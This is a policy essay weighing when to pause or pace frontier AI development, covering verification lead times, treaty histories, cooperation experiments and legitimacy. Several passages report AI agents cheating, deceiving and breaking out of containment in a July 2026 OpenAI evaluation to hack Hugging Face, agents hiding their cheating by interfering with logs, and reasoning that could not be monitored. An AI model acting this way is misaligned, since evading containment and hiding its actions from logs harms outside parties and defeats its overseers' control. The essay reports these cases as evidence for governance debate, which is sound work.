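*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, also argues for an early start because some methods require "serial time", meaning steps that have to follow one another. Physical inspection is an exception because, according to the paper, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centers.

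However, counting declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists proving a negative among the main challenges. A company can show an inspector what it did with a known data center, but it is much harder to show that it has no secret one. The initiative still thinks verification may be workable.

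Few sources estimate the build time in years. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the *AI 2040* plan, estimates that the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. For a deal at the start of 2029, engineers would have to begin in 2027, or by early 2028 at the latest. The plan is demanding because it aims to track 98.5 percent of chips. It also assumes that about ten years remain before somebody could assemble a dangerous amount of untrackable computing power, so verification could be relied on only for a limited time. The one-to-two-year figure is a planning estimate for the technology and excludes the time rival governments would need to accept one another's equipment.

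Verification tools were still unfinished in late 2026. That November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included American and Chinese researchers, described methods that varied in maturity and needed further research and testing before both countries could accept them.

A crude limit could start sooner than a precise one. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong post whose author disclaims expertise, argues that if governments agreed today to pause training, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. Better tools would let the data centers reopen under supervision. A shutdown therefore has a short technical lead time, but its very high cost may lengthen the political stage.

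*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a step between these extremes. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing plan milder than switching off the chips needs such audits, because a company could break almost any limit by using unmonitored computing power. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop verification measures before either country agrees to a limit.

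### How long laws and treaties have taken

The durations below run from the first formal proposal or talks to the day the main obligations took effect, except for the nuclear accident convention, which is measured from the Chernobyl disaster.

| Mechanism | Start | Adopted or signed | Effective date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
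| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers of these models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

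California moved much faster with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That took one year, not counting an earlier attempt. A stricter bill, SB 1047, reached the legislature in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from February 2024, California needed almost two years to adopt a law that does not limit development. The law then still had to be implemented, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still examining the choices California faced in doing so.

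Intrusive verification can take many years to establish, as it did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators needed almost 13 years to agree on a text, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The convention then took more than four years to enter into force, because 65 countries had to ratify it and a further 180 days had to pass. Governments used part of that time to set up an inspectorate in The Hague and train its staff.

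The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they already knew where they disagreed when the final talks began in Moscow. Those talks lasted less than two weeks. The process looks much quicker if it is counted only from the end of the Cuban missile crisis, less than a year before the treaty took effect. The main obstacle was how many inspections each side would allow on its territory to check for underground tests. The treaty left those tests out and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. This removed the need for a new inspection system, but both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

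Governments adopted the notification convention five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before, and the convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. It obliges governments to tell others about an accident whose effects could cross borders, but does not restrict how they run their reactors.

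Both of these quick agreements drew on earlier work and avoided a demanding new verification system. A duty to report AI incidents might follow a crisis just as quickly. A limit on the pace of research inside private companies is closer to the chemical weapons case, because somebody has to inspect the companies. The table leaves out failures, which makes treaties look faster than they are. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still had not entered into force thirty years later.

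### The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026

A government can act much faster when it already has the legal power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department didn't need a new statute or an agreement with a rival. Almost anyone could check compliance by seeing whether the models were still on sale.

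The order was fast because its task was narrow. Withdrawing a finished product does not stop a company from training the next one, and it may free computing power that had been serving customers. To limit research, officials would need access to the company's internal systems and a way to measure progress, and export controls alone provide neither. Like any national measure, such an order also leaves foreign developers free to continue.

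The restriction also lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic's models returned on July 1. An agency that can impose a restriction in a day can usually lift it as quickly, so rivals cannot rely on it as they could on a treaty. Such an order would be most useful to stop a particular release in an emergency, or to hold a model back while slower institutions decide what to do.

### How much can change during the lead time

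METR estimates that AI's time horizon doubles in a little over four months. If it doubled every four months, it would double six times in 24 months, growing 64-fold. A 12-hour time horizon would become 768 hours, about 19 weeks of full-time human work. With METR's range of doubling times, growth over the same period would be between about 25-fold and 130-fold.

Developers would therefore pass a threshold set just above today's models long before the rule took effect. Negotiators also have to start while the danger looks remote. If systems become dangerous at a horizon of 768 hours, negotiators must decide on a mechanism with a 24-month lead time by the time the best horizon reaches 12 hours. With a 12-month lead time, they could wait until it reached 96 hours.

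The choice of scale affects how dramatic the growth sounds, but not when a given system arrives. In the two years it would take the horizon to grow 64-fold, Epoch's index would rise by only about 28 points at its recent rate of about 14 points a year. A system's danger need not grow in proportion to its horizon.

The latest effective date is uncertain, so it is more useful to calculate the chance of meeting it. Suppose the date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 12 to 48 months from now, and the mechanism has a lead time of 24 months. If work starts now, the mechanism takes effect in month 24 and is in time if the date falls in the last 24 months of that 36-month range, a probability of 2/3. If work starts in six months, the mechanism takes effect in month 30, which leaves only 18 of the 36 months and lowers the probability to 1/2.

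The table applies the same calculation to other lead times, including the three from the example of overlapping stages.

| Lead time | Chance of being in time if work starts now | If work starts in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 1/6 | 0 |
| 30 months | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 24 months | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 12 months | 1 | 5/6 |

Within the 36-month window, each month of delay loses about 2.8 percentage points, and each month cut from the lead time gains the same amount. Starting now with a 30-month lead time is therefore equivalent to starting in six months with a 24-month one. Engineers can make up for six months of political delay by building verification tools in the meantime, provided that the tools shorten the rest of the process by as much.

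These figures depend on every date in the window being equally likely. Suppose instead that the latest effective date is either 18 or 42 months away, with equal probability. A mechanism with a 24-month lead time then has a 1/2 chance of taking effect in time, whether work starts now or at any point in the next 18 months. A delay reduces that chance only by the probability that the latest effective date falls between the original completion date and the delayed one.

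Uncertainty about the lead time may not change the average chance of success. If the lead time is equally likely to be 12 or 36 months, the chance is still 2/3. If it is equally likely to be 6 or 42 months, the chance falls to 7/12, because in this calculation finishing before month 12 adds no benefit, while a long overrun still lowers the chance of success. The calculation treats a mechanism as either in time or useless and ignores what people might learn by waiting, so it is not enough to decide whether to wait.

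### How groups respond to uncertain thresholds

Even a group that can work out these odds may not act on them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people can cooperate to avoid a disaster when they do not know how much effort it will take. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip a student bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

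| What the students knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not reduce it. The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent the disaster and save €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. When the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip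 costs €1, so nobody gains by buying one, although it is worth €2 to the group.

The students' promises also became less reliable. When the threshold was known, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was unknown and the loss was fixed, 82 percent bought fewer, even though the groups had proposed higher targets. Many later explained that they had used their proposals to motivate others.

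Developers face a similar uncertainty about how much they would have to slow down to be safe. Better science might help, but only if it locates the threshold very precisely. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could fall. No group avoided disaster when the range was 140 to 160 chips, but 4 of 10 groups avoided it when the range was 145 to 155.

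Hurlstone and colleagues then tested a late warning. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the more precise warning increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent disaster. Researchers who find clear evidence of danger midway through a race may face the same problem, because by then the participants have got used to not cooperating.

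### How groups respond to uncertain deadlines

An unknown deadline has a different effect from an unknown threshold. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) gave 41 groups of six people a fixed target and varied only what they knew about the time left. Each player started with 40 units of money and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each round. If the group had not given 120 by the end, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would lose whatever they had kept.

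Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. In the low-uncertainty groups, the game had a one-third chance of ending after each round from round 8 onward. In the high-uncertainty groups, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after each round from round 6 onward. The average length was ten rounds in every case.

A group that gives 12 units every round reaches the target in round 10, just in time if the deadline is certain. The game lasts that long only 44 percent of the time when uncertainty about the deadline is low, and 41 percent when it is high. To be sure of succeeding, a group would have to average 15 units a round under low uncertainty or 20 under high uncertainty, out of a maximum of 24.

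The players gave earlier when the deadline was uncertain, and the more uncertain it was, the more they gave in the first five rounds. About two thirds of the groups with a known deadline reached the target, and groups with low uncertainty did about as well. Fewer groups succeeded when uncertainty was high, although they had given more at the start. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to give even more when they could not be sure others would do the same.

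Contributions also became less equal under uncertainty, with more players giving well over or well under the fair share of 20 units. Successful groups tended to include people who gave more after others had been generous and less after others had held back. Players can reciprocate like this only if they can see what others have given, which rival AI developers often cannot.

A theoretical study supports the same conclusion. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) model a game in which losses can recur. They find that waiting succeeds only if players' contributions can remove the risk and players know when they have to contribute.

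AI developers are uncertain about both the deadline and how much restraint is enough, and neither main experiment combines the two. If the results carry over, a vague deadline might prompt some developers to act early, while doubt about how much restraint is enough would discourage them from doing their full share. The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over, because each condition had only 10 to 15 groups, most players had small sums at stake, and the players acted for themselves rather than for shareholders or voters. Firms and governments can also write binding contracts, impose sanctions and employ experts to estimate the odds, all of which could make cooperation easier.

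Other differences make the real problem harder. A player who gives nothing keeps some money but gains no power over the others, whereas a developer that refuses to slow down may come to dominate its rivals. The games also have no lead time. Contributions count immediately, so a group that has fallen behind in the ten-round game can still reach the target with large contributions in round 10. If each contribution took three rounds to have an effect, anything given after round 7 would come too late.

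## Acting now or waiting: the arguments premise by premise

People who don't know how close a danger is can hold back before they have good evidence, or wait for the evidence and find that holding back has become harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change the course of a new technology but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw smog and traffic jams. By the time the smog was obvious decades later, millions of people lived in suburbs that they could leave only by car.

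Both halves of the dilemma partly hold for AI in 2026. Developers know much more about the dangers than they did in 2023, because they have watched their own agents cheat, deceive and break into computers. They still do not know how capable a system must be before such behavior becomes catastrophic. Control has also become harder. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are counting on much better models.

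AI is easier to control than cars in one respect. A limit on models that nobody has built yet takes nothing away from people who use today's models, although it costs investors money and delays whatever good the new models would have done. Restricting a model that is already in wide use means taking it away from its users.

*Pause For Thought* summarizes a 2023 online debate about pausing AI development, among people who all considered AI dangerous. Nobody defended the simple six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested that year, partly because most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Some preferred a "surgical" pause, with the leading developers waiting to stop until just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted a "regulatory" pause, lasting until governments had set up an agency to supervise the technology.

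### Whether a later pause would teach more

The case for a surgical pause assumes that safety researchers need strong models to study. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that alignment theories developed before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had anticipated later research.

In a September essay, Amodei agrees with Belrose about the past. Amodei always asked what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do all these things, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. On this view, the premise was a good reason to wait in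 2023 but is now a reason to slow down.

The argument is persuasive about experiments, but David Manheim, who favored the regulatory pause, wanted time to build a monitoring agency. Inspectors can learn to count chips without a stronger model. Governments could also have done that work without slowing AI development. Amodei may therefore be right that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little, even though governments lost three years in which they could have prepared.

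Another problem with the premise is that anyone who relies on it alone will wait forever, because next year's models will nearly always be more informative than this year's. Suppose researchers would learn twice as much from a month-long pause next year as from one now. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a pause next year is more than half as likely as one now and nothing goes badly wrong in between.

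Stronger models may lower that chance. A model that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure. If a few people with a strong model can do work that used to take a large team, inspectors will find it harder to catch a developer who breaks the pause.

Slowing down instead of stopping might avoid part of the trade-off. Working at half speed for 24 months delays developers as much as stopping for 12 months, but it lets researchers see a series of slightly stronger models and fix problems as they appear. However, a half-speed limit is harder to verify than a stop.

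### Whether willingness to pause runs out

Another argument for waiting is based on the premise that companies and voters will tolerate only a fixed total amount of pausing. If that total is a few months, a government that uses those months now will not have them later.

This is plausible for a country's lead over its rivals, which a pause does use up, but using political willingness could increase it. Advocates of an immediate pause argue that much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to stop it, and that people would demand more once they had seen a government succeed. The campaign group PauseAI also argues, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, that the longer a pause takes to arrive, the more people will think it impossible and the more money will go into lobbying against it.

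People's willingness to stop AI development will also change if nobody acts on it. As AI approaches human ability, it becomes more profitable, which makes stopping more costly for companies and investors. It may also take people's jobs, which would make stopping more popular with voters. Nobody knows which effect will be larger.

A pause that achieves little could still use up the existing willingness to pause. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model used slightly underestimates the effect. If the public regards such a delay as a pause, opponents of pausing can point out that it changed almost nothing.

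The related worry is a false alarm. If governments stop AI development and no danger appears, people may refuse to stop it again. How much this matters depends on how likely the danger is in the near term. Suppose the danger arrives either this year, with probability d, or later. Without an earlier false alarm, the world would have a 60 percent chance of managing a pause when the later danger came. After a false alarm, that chance is b. Waiting avoids disaster with probability 0.6(1 − d). Pausing now avoids it with probability d + b(1 − d), which is higher when

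d > (0.6 − b)(1 − d).

| Chance of a later pause after a false alarm (b) | Pausing now is safer if the danger this year exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 9 percent |
| 40 percent | 17 percent |
| 20 percent | 29 percent |

If a first pause made a second more likely, so that b was above 60 percent, pausing now would be safer no matter how great the danger is this year. The calculation assumes that a pause always works and has no downsides, and both assumptions favor acting now.

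Waiting does not remove the problem of false alarms either. A pause that prevents a disaster can look unnecessary whenever it happens, because the disaster never occurs. A later pause is less exposed to this problem only if the evidence for it is stronger by then.

### The lead that a slowdown spends

If one country slows down alone, its rivals catch up. Those who would rather wait say the leader should save its lead for the last and most dangerous stretch, when a few extra months of care would help most. *Pause For Thought* gives an example in which China is two years behind, so the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. On Epoch's scores, the best public Chinese models of 2026 were only a little over four months behind the American ones.

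Pausing may reduce the leader's lead less than it seems, because a follower that copies the leader's models has less to copy when the leader stops. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and pauses for four months. If the follower continues at its old speed, the lead disappears. If the follower slows to half speed, the lead shrinks by only two months, and the leader would have to pause for eight months to lose it entirely. But if the slowdown comes early, researchers will spend the extra time studying weaker models.

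A joint pause would not reduce the lead in this way, so much of the dispute is about whether China would join one. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that American senators disagreed about this on September 30. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would allow rogue agents in its own economy. Gallego's point suggests that Beijing would want control over its own models, but it could want that and still want to develop them quickly.

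Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, and how much depends on how long it takes to learn China's answer. With a four-month lead, a year of inconclusive talks would be too long.

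Another objection from the 2023 debate applies to joint pauses too. Chips keep improving while developers wait, so when the pause ends, AI could improve in one large jump instead of several small ones that researchers could study in turn. People call this a *compute overhang*. According to Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, or grows 16-fold in ten years. At that rate, it would grow only about 15 percent during a six-month pause, so the overhang from better chips is a serious objection only to a long pause. Companies could also add to the overhang by stockpiling chips during the pause. PauseAI would restrict hardware improvements as well, but that would mean policing another industry.

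### Whether today's models are dangerous enough

Many people who support a pause in principle think current models do not justify one. They may be right about the models now on the market. Even some advocates of an immediate pause are nearly certain that no current model could end civilization.

A limit on development, however, applies to the models that come next, so how dangerous current models are does not settle whether to act now. To stop at the last safe moment, a developer would have to predict from its current model that the next one would be dangerous. If the prediction failed, it would have to recognize the danger in the finished model and keep that model contained in the meantime. Containment can fail, as it did when agents escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026.

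The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have caused a catastrophe. That is an extrapolation, since more capable models may also be better aligned. The incident does show that a company can lose control of its agents without intending to take a large risk.

### The time it takes to stop

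The case for acting now starts from the premise that treaties and verification usually take years. One objection is that governments can sometimes act much faster. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within a day. If officials were frightened enough, they could order the few large American developers to stop training, then work out the details. That might achieve most of what a carefully designed domestic pause would, and China would not catch up completely during a few months of negotiation.

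This is a good objection to the claim that nothing can happen quickly, but the June order only stopped sales. A company that keeps developing a model it cannot release may be harder to supervise than one that sells it, because outside researchers can no longer test the model. An emergency order also works only if officials recognize the emergency in time.

Long lead times are a strong reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to restrict development early, because governments can train inspectors and negotiate while companies keep developing AI. An argument for restricting development now needs another premise, such as that the danger is already close or that nobody will prepare seriously until a restriction is in force.

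### Whether a first pause makes a second easier

Advocates of an immediate pause expect it to serve as practice for later ones. Officials would learn what fails, and the inspectors and legal powers would still be in place the next time. They argue that it would be reckless to attempt a pause for the first time when everything depends on it.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that practice can have mixed effects. Scientists learned to develop vaccines much faster, but lockdowns became unpopular, and their opponents had years to organize. Governments may therefore be better equipped technically for another pandemic but face more political resistance. A pause in AI research would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown, so the public might object less, but the companies and investors who bore the cost would have strong reason to organize against it.

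Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry in 2023, that a first pause might never end. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulation so strict that Americans built almost no new nuclear plants for decades. The public blames a regulator for accidents but rarely for inventions that never arrive, so the regulator has little reason to lift a ban. Manheim doubted that a restriction would survive once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

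PauseAI answers by stating in advance that development may resume when developers can build provably safe AI. That condition makes the length of the pause less arbitrary, but anyone who thinks such proof is impossible will see it as a permanent ban.

### Recognizing the danger point

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The driver knows there is an edge somewhere but not where. Häggström first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. The car would still be heading for the edge, so the driver has to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 km/h to 85.

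The comparison is apt because developers have poor instruments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the senators that in 2025 one OpenAI model was already reasoning in a form that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor such reasoning. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that the agents in the July incident had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Developers can also ignore warnings. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

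But stopping the car helps only if the fog will lift or someone can get out and look for the edge on foot. If researchers can learn a lot from the models they already have, as Amodei believes, they can use a pause to study the danger. If they can learn about dangerous models only by building them, they will know no more after a pause than before it. Stopping also has a bigger downside in reality than in the story, where no other cars are trying to get ahead.

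PauseAI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should do what would be best if it were the earliest one possible. The rule protects against complacency, but taken literally it gives a 1 percent chance of disaster next month the same weight as a 90 percent chance. A better rule would weigh the probability of each deadline against the burden of preparing for it. It would still favor an early start on measures that take little effort, such as drafting an emergency law, but would require more evidence for more burdensome ones.

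### The rush before an announced pause

A government or group of companies could agree now to pause AI development at a later date. Critics say companies would borrow money, hire staff and buy chips to get as far as possible before it starts.

Suppose companies learn that a six-month pause will begin in a year. If they respond by working 1.5 times as fast, they make 18 months' progress in the 12 months before the pause. When it ends, they are where they would have been without it. If they work only 1.25 times as fast, they make 15 months' progress, and the pause delays them by three months instead of six. Safety researchers also have less time during the rush to study each model before the next one arrives.

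This effect is smaller if companies are already working near top speed, because an announcement could not make them go much faster. Employees might refuse to join an obvious rush, especially if public opinion had turned against it. Shorter notice also limits the effect. With two weeks' notice, even a company that doubled its speed would gain only two extra weeks of progress.

Some notice is unavoidable, because companies need time to wind down training and to check that their rivals are doing the same. An agreement to stop "as soon as possible" would let each company delay without clearly violating it. A fixed date is easier to check, and every company knows when to expect the others to stop. The choice is therefore between a near date and a distant or unspecified one, and the danger of a rush before the deadline counts against distant dates. Companies can also agree to stop if a particular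 condition is met, which creates different incentives.

### What the OpenAI incident changed

Many people who would rather wait expect a warning event, an accident frightening enough to make governments act but not so bad that it is too late for them to help. The July 2026 incident is the best test of this hope so far. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security evaluation and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hobbhahn called such incidents "our warning shots".

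Legislators reacted quickly. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bipartisan bill would require the top companies to build a shutdown switch that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

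None of this was a limit on the pace of development. On September 29, ten weeks after the disclosure, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page document that formalizes industry self-regulation. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding", David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". At a Senate hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm was still urging Congress to pass new laws.

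People also drew different lessons from the same event. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, concluded that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Hobbhahn wanted independent testing throughout development. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought existing computer crime laws were probably sufficient. Liability and computer crime laws might make companies more careful, but neither sets the pace of AI development.

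The OpenAI incident did have some effect, since it was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing to pace the frontier, along with AI's growing role in AI research. By November the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed this but does not attribute it to the OpenAI incident. Other events also prompted action. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that a bipartisan Senate bill came about largely because an Anthropic researcher resigned.

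One mild incident cannot show how governments would respond to a severe one. A disaster that killed people might lead to binding limits within weeks. But a plan that relies on a warning works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe, becomes public, persuades officials that the danger is general, leads them to adopt a measure that addresses it, and leaves enough time for the measure to work. If each of these five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the plan has a 33 percent chance of working. The July incident met the first two conditions and only partly met the third and fourth. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public, and a highly capable AI that wanted to take control would have good reason not to give a warning.

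### Disagreements of fact and of value

After the 2023 debate, Manheim concluded that the great majority of disagreements were about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. Manheim therefore hoped the two sides would converge as evidence accumulated.

Three years later they have converged a little. Amodei now wants to slow down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to stop until developers know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely. They differ mainly on how long that will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows,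 so he expects an international agreement will be necessary. Progress on alignment over the next year should show which of them is closer to right, if they can agree beforehand on what would count as progress.

The case for delaying advanced AI depends heavily on predictions, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 0.375 points. Somebody who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a delay that lowered the risk by a fraction of a percentage point. Opponents of a pause usually deny that it would lower the risk,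 arguing that less careful developers would catch up or that AI would improve in a dangerous jump afterwards.

The balance of risks is different for a long delay. *Pause For Thought* estimates about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50 percent chance that a world without AI collapses or badly declines within a century. Those estimates favor short, well-chosen pauses over a permanent ban. They are guesses, and a reader with the same values who thinks civilization is sturdier could accept a much longer pause.

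Even if everyone made the same predictions, people would still disagree about how much weight to give patients who cannot wait for a cure, such as Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. They would also disagree about how bad it would be for an authoritarian state to lead in AI. Suppose everyone agrees that a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of an authoritarian lead by 10 points. The pause is worthwhile only if such a lead would be less than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe, which no experiment can determine.

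People who agree on the right pace can still disagree about who should set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Amodei proposes to slow a race that his own company is currently winning.

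## What acting early does to legitimacy

Karpf's objection is about legitimacy, since a company could choose the right pace for AI and still have no right to impose it on everyone else. Political scientists usually judge legitimacy in three ways. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished *input legitimacy*, which depends on who takes part in a decision, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on how well the decision works. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on how officials reach and carry out the decision, including whether they work openly, consult outsiders and answer for their mistakes.

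Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept an unelected central bank because it keeps prices stable, or a clumsy law because their representatives chose it. A fair process cannot make a rule legitimate if nobody wanted it and it does not work, but a secretive or corrupt process can discredit even a popular and effective rule.

### How timing affects each source

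| Source of legitimacy | If a limit comes early | If a limit comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Few people outside the companies understand the technology, but nobody is sure who will gain from the rule | More people know what they have at stake, but the companies are richer and have more to protect |
| Process | Legislators have time for hearings and revisions | Officials may have to act in an emergency, with little debate |
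| Results | There is little evidence of harm, and success is hard to see | The harm is plain, but the limit may fail to prevent it |

Uncertainty about who will gain can make an early rule fairer. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people who cannot tell how a rule will affect them have reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. A company that does not know whether it will lead or trail in five years might accept a limit that treats leaders and followers alike. By September 2026 Anthropic looked like the leader, so its rivals had grounds to distrust any limit it proposed.

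A short delay can improve the evidence without shortening consultation. Suppose a limit must be working in 24 months, inspectors need 6 months to prepare, and proper consultation takes 12. The government can wait 6 months for better evidence and still consult properly. After that, each month of waiting takes a month away from consultation. If faster AI progress means the limit must be working in 15 months, only 9 months are left for consultation even if the government starts at once.

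Early action helps legitimacy only if officials use the extra time to consult people and publish evidence that outsiders can check. If a few experts draft an early limit in private, it rests on weak evidence, like other early rules, and gets as little debate as a late one.

### Whether the leading companies are writing rules for themselves

In October 2025, well before the companies called for a slowdown, David Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. But sincerity does not settle whether the charge is right. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but still expects the proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way.

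Sacks gave a more specific reason after Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the proposed requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent at one that earns $50 million.

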